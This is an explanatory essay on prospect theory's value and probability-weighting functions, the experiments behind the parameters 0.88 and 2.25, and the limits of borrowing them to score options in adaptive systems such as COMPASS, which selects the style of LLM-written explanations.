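# Prospect Theory as a Utility Model for Choosing What to Show Users

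## How prospect theory scores an option

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose when they are unsure what each choice will bring. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) built it to explain students' and university staff's answers to questions about hypothetical gambles, many of which contradicted the standard economic account of choice. In their model, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, the level they treat as neutral, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Most applications have been in economics, but some software designers have used its formula for gains and losses to score what their programs show to people.

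Such programs are adaptive systems, which change what they show in response to feedback or to estimates of the user's state. An option can be anything a user is able to accept or reject, such as an explanation, a route, a product or an answer. The system shows one of several options and observes only whether the user accepts it. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) simulates a simple version of this task. An assistant proposes a move to another state, which happens only if the user accepts. The assistant gets two proposals and isn't told which of two sets of preferences the user has. It can use the first proposal on a less valuable option because the user's response to that option reveals more about the preferences. Comparing proposals requires a number for each. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) computes such a number for explanations, using an exponent of 0.88 from prospect theory.

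### Expected utility

The standard account is expected utility theory. It gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, multiplies that number by the probability of the outcome, and adds up the products:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the theory, people choose the prospect with the highest total. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) notes that most people prefer $800 for sure to an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. Expected utility can explain this if u flattens as money increases. With a square-root utility, and counting from zero, the sure sum scores 28.3 and the gamble scores 0.85 × 31.6, or 26.9. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) explains that a person in this model avoids risk everywhere if and only if u is concave,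 meaning that it bends downward throughout.

In nearly all applications x is the person's final wealth, including what they already had. Two problems from 1979 are evidence against that assumption. Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds, about a third of a family's monthly income, and to choose between a further 500 for sure and an even chance of a further 1,000. Of these, 84% chose the sure 500. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Here 69% took the gamble. Counting the initial gift, the sure choice in both problems leaves a person 1,500 better off, and the gamble leaves them 1,000 or 2,000 better off with equal probability. A utility of final wealth therefore gives no reason for the majority choice to differ between the two problems. The respondents seem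 to have ignored the initial gift and looked only at the change that came after it.

Expected utility still has wide support as a standard for how people should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that researchers no longer generally consider it an adequate description of how people actually choose, and that the best-known alternative is probably Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of prospect theory.

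### Framing and valuation

That revision, *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), divides a choice into two phases. During framing, the person forms a picture of the available acts and their possible outcomes. During valuation, the person assigns a value to each prospect as framed and chooses accordingly. The 1979 paper called these phases editing and evaluation, and it listed some of the steps in editing. People code outcomes as gains or losses, drop whatever the options have in common (which would account for the neglected gift), and round off awkward numbers. The order of these steps can change what they compare.

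A change of wording alone can alter the frame. In their 1984 article, Kahneman and Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. When respondents read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When a second group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it.

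All of the theory's formulas describe the valuation phase. For the earlier framing phase, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available", although they thought a fair amount was known about the rules people follow. Two decades later, Barberis (2012) wrote in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics* that a main reason economists had been slow to apply the theory was that it is still often unclear what counts as a gain or a loss in a given setting. The designer of an adaptive system faces the same problem and has to decide what quantity goes into the theory's curve and where zero lies.

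### The value function

The curve is the value function, v(x). Its input x is a gain or loss relative to the reference point, and its output is the subjective value of that change:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

The exponent α sets how much the curve bends, and at α = 1 each half is a straight line. The loss weight λ multiplies only losses. v is zero at the reference point and rises strictly with x, so a better outcome always has a higher value. The common settings, α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, are medians from the 1992 experiment on money gambles. The general form has a separate exponent for losses, usually β, but its median was also 0.88.

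At these settings, v(10) is about 7.6, v(20) about 14.0 and v(−10) about −17.1. The first ten units of gain therefore add 7.6, the next ten add 6.4, and going from 100 to 110 adds only 5.0. This pattern, in which a change matters less the further it lies from the reference point, is called diminishing sensitivity. It also applies to losses, where the first ten units subtract 17.1 and the next ten subtract 14.3. The curvature is mild, since doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84, compared with 2 for a straight line.

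Loss aversion is the tendency of a loss to count for more than an equal gain. For example, v(−10) is 2.25 times as large in magnitude as v(10). This ratio is the same for changes of any size because gains and losses have the same exponent here.

### Probability weights and the choice rule

Prospect theory also changes how probabilities enter the sum. A separate curve, the probability weighting function, turns a stated probability p into a decision weight:

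w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ, which is separate from α, had a median of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses in 1992. At 0.61, probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 receive weights of 0.19, 0.42 and 0.71, so small chances count for more than their probability and large ones for less. Certainty keeps a weight of 1. Kahneman and Tversky stress that these weights are not mistaken beliefs. A person may know that a coin is fair and still give heads a weight below one half when valuing a bet on it.

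The value V of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its weight. For an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10, V is 0.42 × 14.0 − 0.45 × 17.1, or about −1.9, so the model predicts that a person will turn down the bet, although it pays 5 on average. With several gains or several losses, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities. For example, if a die pays 2, 4 or 6 when it lands on that number, the weight on winning 4 is w(1/3) − w(1/6), the weight of winning at least 4 minus the weight of winning more than 4. Using cumulative probabilities keeps the model from preferring a prospect that is plainly worse than another. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) applies the same value and weighting functions to planning problems with many steps.

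People do not always choose the option with the higher value, so a model needs a choice rule that turns a difference in value into a probability. The usual one is logistic:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(A) − V(B))/T))

If the two options have equal values, the user chooses each with probability one half. The temperature T sets how large the difference in value must be for the choice to become predictable. The rule does not depend on prospect theory, and *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) applies it to both expected utility and prospect theory. When the user can only accept or reject an option, B is rejection, and its value is zero if rejecting leaves the user at the reference point.

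### When the curve changes the choice

For many systems, none of these parameters affects which option ranks first. If every option has a single certain outcome, and all the outcomes lie on one scale, any strictly increasing value function ranks the options in the same order. This is because a certain outcome has a weight of 1, so the option's value is v(x), and v(x) exceeds v(y) exactly when x exceeds y. The table scores three routes by the minutes they save, under four settings.

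| Route | Minutes saved | α = 1, λ = 1, reference 0 | α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, reference 0 | α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, reference 12 | α = 0.5, λ = 5, reference 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4.1 | −12.5 | −13.2 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 7.6 | −4.1 | −7.1 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 14.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

C comes first and A last in every column, so a designer who replaced a plain count of minutes with prospect theory would show the same routes. This result requires all options to share one reference point and one set of parameters. If the system measures each route against a different baseline, the differences between baselines can change the order.

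The result does not hold when outcomes are uncertain, because changing the utilities can change which option has the higher average even if the outcomes keep their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One prospect gives an even chance of utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first prospect ranks higher. If the 5 becomes a 10, the four outcomes keep their order, but the averages are now 3 and 5, so the second prospect ranks higher.

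Each parameter of the value function can reverse a choice in this way. With unweighted probabilities, a linear v gives a sure gain of 10 the same score as an even chance of 20 or nothing. At α = 0.88, the sure gain scores higher, 7.6 to 7.0. If the reference point moves up to 20, the same outcomes become a sure loss of 10 and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing, and the gamble scores higher, −15.7 to −17.1. The two problems from 1979 show the same pattern. The loss weight λ matters when a prospect mixes gains and losses. With the exponent at 0.88, an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10 has a positive value if λ is below about 1.84 and a negative value if it is above.

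The scores of options with several attributes depend on the same parameters even when nothing is uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended the theory to such cases, where a change of reference point often reverses a preference. Suppose one route is 20 minutes faster than another and costs 15 euros more, a minute counts as much as a euro, and the values of the two attributes add. With a linear value function and no loss aversion, the fast route scores 5 higher, whichever route the user takes now. With the 1992 parameters, switching from the slow route to the fast one gains 20 minutes and loses 15 euros, which scores 14.0 − 24.4 = −10.4. Switching from the fast route to the slow one loses 20 minutes and gains 15 euros, which scores −31.4 + 10.8 = −20.6. Both scores are negative, so users of either route keep their current one.

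The parameters also matter when the system compares a value with something that has not passed through the same curve. Suppose a system interrupts the user only if an option's score exceeds a fixed threshold of 8 minutes. An option that saves 10 minutes passes if value is linear, but fails under the curve because v(10) = 7.6. The choice of units matters too. Saving 12 minutes scores 8.9 and passes, but the same saving in seconds scores 327 and fails against a threshold of 480. Applying v to the threshold as well removes the problem, because the system then compares two amounts, both certain, on the same scale. If the threshold is zero, α and λ don't affect the result, because whether v(x) is positive depends only on the reference point.

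The logistic choice rule always makes this kind of comparison, because it divides a difference in value by T. The curve can therefore change how often users are predicted to accept options with certain outcomes without changing how those options rank. With a straight line and a temperature of 5, the model predicts that people will choose a gain of 20 over one of 10 88% of the time, and a gain of 120 over one of 110 just as often. With α = 0.88, the predicted rates are 78% for the first pair and 73% for the second.

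## What the experiments behind 0.88 and 2.25 measured

The exponent of 0.88 and the loss weight of 2.25 come from one experiment on 25 people, which Tversky and Kahneman ran for their 1992 paper. They wanted to learn the shapes of the value and weighting functions, and they cared less about the numbers.

### The 1992 procedure

The participants were 25 graduate students at Stanford or Berkeley, 13 women and 12 men, with no specific training in decision theory. Each came for three one-hour sessions several days apart. They received $25 regardless of their choices in the gambles, which were not played for money.

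A computer displayed one gamble at a time, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, along with its average payoff. It also listed seven sure amounts between the two outcomes, and the participant chose between the gamble and each amount. The computer then offered seven more amounts in the narrower range where the participant had switched from refusing to accepting. The midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused served as the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the participant finds as good as the gamble. Participants therefore never had to name a price. If they accepted an amount lower than one they had already refused, the computer rejected the answer and showed the problem again.

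Each participant valued 28 prospects with gains and 28 with losses. Every prospect had two possible outcomes, with probabilities between 1% and 99% and stakes of up to $400. Participants mostly took risks to win an unlikely gain or avoid a likely loss, and mostly avoided risk with likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 participants showed it in full. For example, the median participant valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78.

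Eight further problems used only even chances. In four of them, participants considered a gamble in which they could lose a fixed sum or win an amount that the computer varied to find the smallest gain they would accept. The median gain required was about twice the loss: $61 against a loss of $25, $101 against $50, $202 against $100 and $280 against $150.

In the other four problems, participants matched one gamble to another. Two of these involved both gains and losses and gave similar results. The other two involved only gains. In one, participants set x so that an even chance of $20 or x was as attractive as an even chance of $50 or $120. The median x was $149, so adding $29 to the better outcome was enough to make up for taking $30 from the worse one. From these two problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that "the curvature of the value function for gains is slight".

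### Why a power function

The formula x^α came from a regularity in the certainty equivalents that Tversky and Kahneman call preference homogeneity. Multiplying every outcome of a prospect by a constant multiplies its certainty equivalent by the same constant. For example, someone who values an even chance of $100 at $36 would value an even chance of $200 at $72. In prospect theory, this property holds if and only if the value function is a power function on each side of zero.

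One direction is easy to see for a prospect that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its certainty equivalent c is the sum whose value equals that of the prospect:

c^α = w(p) x^α, so c/x = w(p)^(1/α)

In the model, the ratio of a gamble's certainty equivalent to its prize, c/x, depends on the probability but not on the stake. In the data, the median ratio for an even chance was 0.42 at $50, 0.36 at $100 and 0.38 at $200. The fit was poorer for unlikely gains, where a 10% chance was worth 18% of the prize at $50 and 10% at $200. Tversky and Kahneman judged this property, called homogeneity, a good approximation overall, although certainty equivalents for gains rose slightly more slowly than the stakes.

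Tversky and Kahneman fitted the value and weighting functions to each of the 25 participants' answers. The usual settings, including 0.88 and 2.25, are the medians of the resulting estimates.

"Advances in Prospect Theory" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes the fit that produced 0.88 and 2.25 in one paragraph. Tversky and Kahneman explain that choosing a formula in advance mixes a test of the theory with a test of the formula. They therefore "focused here on the qualitative properties of the data" and estimated parameters only to describe the results compactly.

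Individual answers were also noisy. Participants saw six prospects again in a later session, and the correlation across participants between their first and second certainty equivalents averaged 0.55. The first answer therefore accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the second. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that an analysis of individual differences has to combine many problems. A designer who fits a separate curve to each user from a few responses should expect at least as much noise.

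### Using one parameter without the others

In the equation for c/x, changing the exponent can have the same effect as changing the weighting function. At the 1992 medians, an even chance has a weight of 0.42, so the predicted ratio is 0.42^(1/0.88), or 0.37. A linear value function with a weight of 0.37 predicts the same ratio. Gambles with a single prize therefore can't separate the effect of the exponent from that of the weighting function. The estimate of 0.88 depends on the formula that Tversky and Kahneman chose for w and on the prospects with two non-zero outcomes.

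The table compares the median answers for a chance of winning $100 with two sets of predictions. Both sets use the exponent, but only one applies the weighting function to the stated probabilities.

| Chance of $100 | Average payoff | Median answer | α = 0.88, γ = 0.61 | α = 0.88, no weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $10 | $3 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $25 | $21 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $37 | $45 |
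| 75% | $75 | $52 | $53 | $72 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $77 | $94 |

With both functions, the predictions are close except at 5%. With the exponent alone, they are worse than a plain average at 5% and 25%, and only a little better at the other three probabilities. No single exponent would fix the last column, because matching the answers takes an exponent of 1.52 at 5%, 0.68 at 50% and 0.44 at 75%. Most of the departure from the average payoff in this experiment came from the treatment of probabilities, which a system leaves out if it scores uncertain options with x^0.88 and the plain probabilities.

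The estimate of the loss weight, λ, rests on fewer problems than the estimate of the exponent. When a person compares a gamble with only losses to a sure loss, λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. It doesn't affect choices among gains either. Of the 64 problems, only the six that mixed gains with losses provided information about λ, and all six used even chances.

The parameters do not reproduce the answers to those problems well. Consider the even chance of losing $100. At the medians, the weight of a one-half probability is 0.421 for gains and 0.454 for losses, so the gain x that makes the gamble just acceptable satisfies

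0.421 × x^0.88 = 2.25 × 0.454 × 100^0.88

This gives x = $274, while the median participant asked for $202. The model also predicts a gain-to-loss ratio of 2.74 at every stake. The observed ratios were all lower, at 2.44, 2.02, 2.02 and 1.87 as the loss rose from $25 to $150.

One reason could be that each median was taken separately across the 25 participants. The person with the median exponent may not have the median loss weight, so the two values together may describe nobody. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman got essentially the same parameters when they fitted the model to the median answers. A joint fit also spreads its errors over all the problems, few of which were mixed.

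The meaning of the 2.25 loss weight, λ, depends on the rest of the formula. With a straight-line value function and no probability weighting, it implies that people need a possible gain of $225 to offset an even chance of losing $100. Adding the exponent raises this to $251, and adding the probability weights as well raises it to $274. The actual answer in the 1992 experiment was $202, which implies a λ of 2.02 with a straight line and no weighting, 1.86 with the exponent, and 1.72 with both the exponent and the weights. A designer who wants to borrow the finding that gains had to be about twice as large as losses would do better to choose the λ that reproduces it in their own formula.

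### The 1979 problems and their replication

The earlier paper contains no estimate of either number. Kahneman and Tversky described the shape of the value function without giving a formula, and they supported it with the percentages of people who chose each option in hypothetical problems. Each respondent answered at most a dozen problems. They assumed that people often know how they would behave in a real choice and have no particular reason to hide it.

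Two patterns from those problems matter most for the model. The first is the certainty effect. Of 95 respondents, 80% preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky cut both probabilities to a quarter, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. A similar switch occurred with holidays, so the effect is not limited to money. The second is the reflection effect, in which preferences reverse when gains become losses. In the loss version of the first choice, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

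In 2020, researchers repeated 17 of the 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, converting the sums to present-day local money. Sixteen of these problems had produced a clear majority in 1979, and in the pooled results the majority chose the same option in 15 of them. Of the 304 results for individual problems in individual countries, 247 (81%) were statistically significant in the original direction.

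The effects were usually weaker than in 1979, with a less lopsided preference in 77% of these separate comparisons. The reflection effect was the least reliable of the six effects tested. It appeared in 73% of the comparisons, while the other five appeared in every country. In one pair of problems, respondents divided about evenly over both the gains and the losses, so there was no preference to reverse.

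This is strong evidence for the direction of the 1979 choices, at least among people like those in the sample, whose median age was 29 and two-thirds of whom were university-educated. It is not evidence for 0.88, because the researchers repeated the 1979 choices, not the 1992 measurements, and many different curves would produce the same majorities.

### Later estimates of the curve

*A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2009) is a better test of the curve's general shape. It measured the value function and the weighting function, for gains and losses of money, in a representative sample of 1,935 members of the public. The value function was less curved than in older studies that assume expected utility. Those studies have no weighting function, so all caution about gambles shows up as curvature in the value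 function. The working-paper version also reports that the curve for losses bent in the direction that diminishing sensitivity implies, and that the loss weight was a moderate 1.6. The mild curvature found in 1992 was therefore not limited to graduate students, but it still described choices about money with stated odds.

The method of measurement can also change the curve. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that decision weights depend on the wording of the prospects and on the number, spacing and size of the outcomes. They cited evidence that the weighting function curves more when the outcomes are far apart. They also noted that people generally put a higher value on a gamble when they name a selling price for it than when they choose between it and sure sums.

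Stewart, Reimers and Harris reported in 2015 that the fitted value function also depends on the amounts on offer. They suggest that people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have seen. If most of those amounts are small, a rise from 10 to 20 passes many of them and a rise from 110 to 120 passes few, so the fitted curve flattens as amounts grow. If most are large, the curve can steepen instead.

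This matters more for an adaptive system than for a laboratory, since the system controls the range. Suppose a route planner begins with routes that save 2 to 10 minutes and later learns to find some that save 30. If users judge savings against the routes they have seen, a curve fitted in the first month may be wrong by the third, even though their needs haven't changed.

### Stated odds and odds learned from use

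Participants in the 1992 study read the probabilities and the average payoff on the screen. Users of an adaptive system rarely have either. They learn from experience how often a suggested route is faster or an answer is wrong.

Whether people read the odds or learn them by sampling outcomes can reverse how they treat rare outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learned the odds by sampling chose as if they gave rare outcomes less weight than people who read the odds did. The 1992 weighting function gives rare outcomes more weight than their probability.

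Small samples account for part of this gap. Suppose an option fails 5% of the time. After ten uses, about 60% of users will not have seen a failure (0.95^10 = 0.60), and their own experience gives them no reason to allow for one. A user who has seen one failure in those ten uses has seen a 10% failure rate, double the true rate. With the 1992 parameter for losses, the model gives the failure a weight of 0.11, about twice its probability, for every user. That weight is too high for most users and may match the others only by coincidence.

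What a user learns also depends on which options they accept. If an option fails the first time, a user may reject it from then on and never find out that it usually works. A user who has a lucky start keeps using it and can correct their estimate with each further use. Two users with the same value function can therefore accept the same option at very different rates. A model that assumes both know the true odds would wrongly attribute this difference to their attitudes to gains and losses.

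A single weighting function may not be enough even when people judge the odds themselves. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people prefer bets on uncertain events in their own area of expertise to bets on chance devices with matched odds, and they infer that different domains call for different functions. An experienced driver might need one function for judging a route and another for judging a medical explanation.

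The designer can avoid some of these problems by displaying the odds, as the experimenters did. If the system's estimates are accurate, this brings the user's task closer to the one in the laboratory. If users also have long experience with the option, the designer still has to find out whether they rely on the display or on memory.

### Do the patterns come from risk or from difficulty?

More recently, researchers have disputed what causes these patterns. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether they still appear when nothing is uncertain. The experiment described each lottery as 100 boxes containing sums of money, for example 90 boxes with $25 each and 10 with nothing. In the lottery, the participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In the matching task, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant received the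 average value of all the boxes, here $22.50 for certain.

A mirror's value can be calculated with arithmetic, so anyone who values this one below $22.50 is making a mistake that can lose them money. The 184 people in the main experiment still undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued those with few, much as they did with the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

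Loss aversion was about 80% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. The boxes held a fixed loss and a larger or smaller gain in equal numbers, so accepting a mirror was safe whenever the gain exceeded the loss. Many participants accepted only when the gain was larger still. People whose lottery valuations departed further from the average payoff in the direction prospect theory predicts tended to show the same departure with mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in valuing complicated objects rather than from preferences about risk.

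In another version of the experiment, participants stated a value directly instead of choosing from a list of sure amounts. Switching between the two methods changed the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

Critics replied that many participants had not understood the task. Simonsohn (2025) bases this argument, in *“Complexity” 2*, on a reanalysis with Banki, Walatka and Wu, which found that three-quarters of Oprea's participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts and mirrors at their exact value. Simonsohn attributes the remaining errors on mirrors to participants confusing them with lotteries and to random answers.

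Random answers can look like the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks at random from a scale running from $0 to $25 will answer $12.50 on average. That is far above the $2.50 expected value of a 10% chance of $25 and far below the $22.50 expected value of a 90% chance. The critics also found that about a fifth of the participants gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for the 10% chance than for the 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

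In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer errors as they went along. Among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. Simonsohn objected that the average describes few of these participants. For the mirror with ten full boxes, only 3% of them gave a value near the average.

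The two sides describe different parts of the same data. Among participants who answered every question correctly, most valued a typical mirror correctly, and the rest were more likely to err in one direction than the other. Experiments with simpler choices have not settled the matter. Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries, while an experiment by Wu with clearer instructions found large differences.

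Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the patterns can occur without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the shape of the value function on responses to gains and losses without risk, such as changes in temperature and brightness, and then proposed that it would carry over to gambles. They also described departures from expected utility as normatively unacceptable. Wakker thinks complexity helps explain the patterns and does not replace them. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that the 2024 paper discards prospect theory in favour of complexity.

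Wakker's point is mildly encouraging for someone scoring options, because a curve that describes riskless judgments could apply to an option with a certain outcome. But if Oprea is even partly right, the parameters depend on how hard an option is to evaluate. A user who has to combine time, cost and reliability in their head may show a strong prospect-theory pattern that weakens once the screen shows a total. Parameters fitted to one layout might then fail on another, and a designer who treats them as fixed traits of the user would build the difficulty of the old layout into the score.

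### From the laboratory to an adaptive system

The table sets the conditions of the 1979 and 1992 experiments against those that an adaptive system usually meets.

| Condition | In the experiments | In an adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Mostly sums of money | Time, effort, understanding or enjoyment, often without a common unit |
| Odds | Stated as numbers | Usually learned from use or guessed |
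| Choices | Separate hypothetical problems | Repeated decisions about similar options |
| Consequences | None, since nobody played the gambles | Users live with what they accept and learn from it |
| Responses | A choice between two prospects, or between a gamble and a series of sure sums | Acceptance or rejection of one option |
| Zero point | Usually no change in money, set by the wording | Chosen by the designer or inferred from behaviour |
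| Range of outcomes | Fixed by the experimenter | Changes as the system changes what it shows |
| People | Mostly students and university staff | Anyone who uses the system |

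## What to apply the curve to: outcomes or acceptance rates

In the experiments that produced the exponent 0.88, it was applied to outcomes, nearly always sums of money. COMPASS, a system that Vázquez and colleagues presented in *Mind the Prompt* in April 2026, applies it to the acceptance rate, the estimated probability that a user accepts an option. The two formulas look alike but can rank options differently.

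### How COMPASS chooses an explanation

COMPASS explains task plans, which divide work among a team of robots and people. One of its two test cases is a building site with three robots and one worker. Vazquez (2026) points out in *How can LLMs learn to 'read the room'?* that people on such a site need different explanations. An AI expert wants the probability that the plan will succeed, a site manager wants costs and deadlines, and a worker wants clear steps. The same person may also find an explanation easy to follow at 9 a.m. but too complex at 6 p.m.

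A language model writes the explanation from instructions. COMPASS fills in three blanks in those instructions: the level of detail (long or short), the tone (technical or casual) and the format (a step-by-step list, a paragraph or bullet points). The best choice depends partly on the user's attention and understanding, which the system cannot observe.

COMPASS therefore uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for making decisions in steps when part of the situation is hidden. It keeps a probability for each possible hidden state of the user and picks the options with the highest average score under these probabilities, which are together called a belief. The belief comes from the user's profile, such as AI expert or non-expert, and from a predictor that classifies attention or understanding as low, medium or high. Since the predictor is sometimes wrong, the model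 also needs data on how often each predicted level occurs with each true level. Vázquez and colleagues assume that a suitable predictor exists and did not build one.

The POMDP formulation adds little here. In the model as printed, selecting an option moves the process to the next gap without changing the user's hidden state, and the total score is the sum of the scores for the three gaps. The best policy is therefore to pick the best detail, tone and format separately, which a designer could do with a short calculation.

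### The score

For each profile, COMPASS counts how often users accepted and rejected explanations written with each option. It estimates the acceptance rate from these counts:

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

The added numbers act like one acceptance and one rejection before any real feedback. An untried option starts at 0.5, and a single response cannot push the estimate to 0 or 1. The score is then:

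utility = 5 + κ × 15 × r^0.88

The factor κ (kappa) is 1 when the option matches the user's hidden state, 0.75 when it partially matches and 0.5 when it doesn't match.

Suppose the belief gives low attention a probability of 70%. A long explanation matches high attention and a short one matches low attention, with κ equal to 1 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch. The average κ is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 for the long explanation and 0.85 for the short one. With acceptance rates of 0.77 and 0.60, they score 12.7 and 13.1, so COMPASS would choose the short explanation even though users accept the long one more often.

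Vázquez and colleagues illustrate how COMPASS adapts with an invented series of requests. An AI expert first receives a long, technical explanation in a paragraph. Other AI experts then respond to explanations in that format, and the counts go from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 and 57. The acceptance rate falls from 30/39 (0.77) to 35/93 (0.38), the utility at full match falls from 16.9 to 11.3, and COMPASS switches to a step-by-step list. Later the predictor classifies the expert as probably tired, and COMPASS switches to a short explanation with bullet points. The acceptance counts have not changed, so this second switch comes from the belief about the expert's state.

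A rejection applies to the whole explanation, so the 49 new rejections may have been about length or tone. In this example, they count against the paragraph format.

### What remains of prospect theory

Vázquez and colleagues call the 5 in the formula a reference point, and they chose a positive number because a poor explanation is better than none. They also note that changing the 5, or the maximum of 20, does not affect which options COMPASS picks. That is correct, since every option receives the same 5 and the same factor of 15, but it means the 5 does not act as a reference point. Prospect theory subtracts the reference point before applying the curve, whereas COMPASS adds the 5 afterwards. The 5 would matter if COMPASS could also show nothing and scored that choice separately, but it always produces an explanation.

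The formula also leaves out losses. The loss weight λ does not appear, and because r is never negative, no option can score below 5, however often users reject it. The paper's definition of the decision model allows only rewards of zero or more. A designer who added losses would also have to change κ, because a mismatch with the user's state would otherwise make a bad option look better. For example, multiplying a loss of 10 by 0.5 gives a loss of only 5.

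Only the exponent is left, and it rarely matters. If two options have the same κ, the one with the higher acceptance rate also has the higher r^0.88. The exponent can change the choice only when κ differs. Suppose option A matches the user's state and option B matches it partially. COMPASS prefers A when

r_A^0.88 > 0.75 × r_B^0.88

which is the same as r_A / r_B > 0.75^(1/0.88), or about 0.72. With a straight line in place of the curve, the threshold would be 0.75. The exponent therefore changes the choice only when the ratio of the two acceptance rates lies between about 0.72 and 0.75. If users accept B 80% of the time, A's rate has to fall between 57.7% and 60%. When B is a complete mismatch, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.50, and no belief about the user can make it wider than that.

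A few dozen responses are not enough to estimate the rates this precisely. After 29 acceptances and 8 rejections, the estimate of 0.77 has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The choice of κ matters more than the exponent. Raising its value for a partial match from 0.75 to 0.80 moves the threshold from 0.72 to 0.78, and the paper gives no data to support either 0.75 or 0.5. With enough feedback, a designer could drop κ and estimate a separate acceptance rate for each predicted level of attention.

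### An acceptance rate is a probability

The exponent of 0.88 belongs to prospect theory's curve for outcomes, and probabilities have their own curve, the weighting function w(p). This curve also shows diminishing sensitivity, but with distance from two points, impossibility and certainty. Tversky and Kahneman explain that raising the chance of a prize by 0.1 therefore has more effect from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1 than from 0.3 to 0.4. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, combines 812 estimates from 166 papers, and its average results fit diminishing sensitivity for both outcomes and probabilities.

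The table gives the increase in value for several rises in the acceptance rate.

| Rise in acceptance rate | Straight line | r^0.88 | w(r) with γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.095 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.053 |
| 85% to 95% | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.139 |
| 95% to 98% | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.078 |

Under r^0.88, a rise in acceptance rate from 20% to 30% is worth more than one from 85% to 95%. Under the 1992 weighting function, the rise to 95% is worth more than twice as much as the rise to 30%. So a designer who applies r^0.88 to acceptance rates gets nearly the opposite of prospect theory's treatment of probabilities, at least for rates above 20%.

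Vázquez and colleagues support the exponent with their own example, in which going from 20% to 30% brings more utility than going from 95% to 98%. A straight line gives the same answer, because the first rise is ten points and the second is three. The weighting function again gives the opposite answer, although 98% lies outside the 5% to 95% range for which Tversky and Kahneman report a good fit.

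Replacing r^0.88 with w(r) would not fix the score. The weighting function describes how people treat the odds of a gamble they face. A user reading an explanation faces no such gamble, because they decide whether to accept it. The acceptance rate measures the system's uncertainty about the user, and the system has no reason to copy a human distortion of odds when it calculates an average. *KTO* (2024), a method for training language models that uses prospect theory's value function, leaves out the weighting function for a related reason. People do not see the probabilities of the outputs a model might have produced.

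### Favouring weak options on purpose

Someone could defend r^0.88 as a rule the designer has chosen, without appealing to psychology. Vázquez and colleagues say they want improvements to poorly performing prompts to count for more than equal improvements to good ones. That can be a reasonable aim. For example, a company may care more about a group of users who reject most explanations than about a group who already accept nearly all of them.

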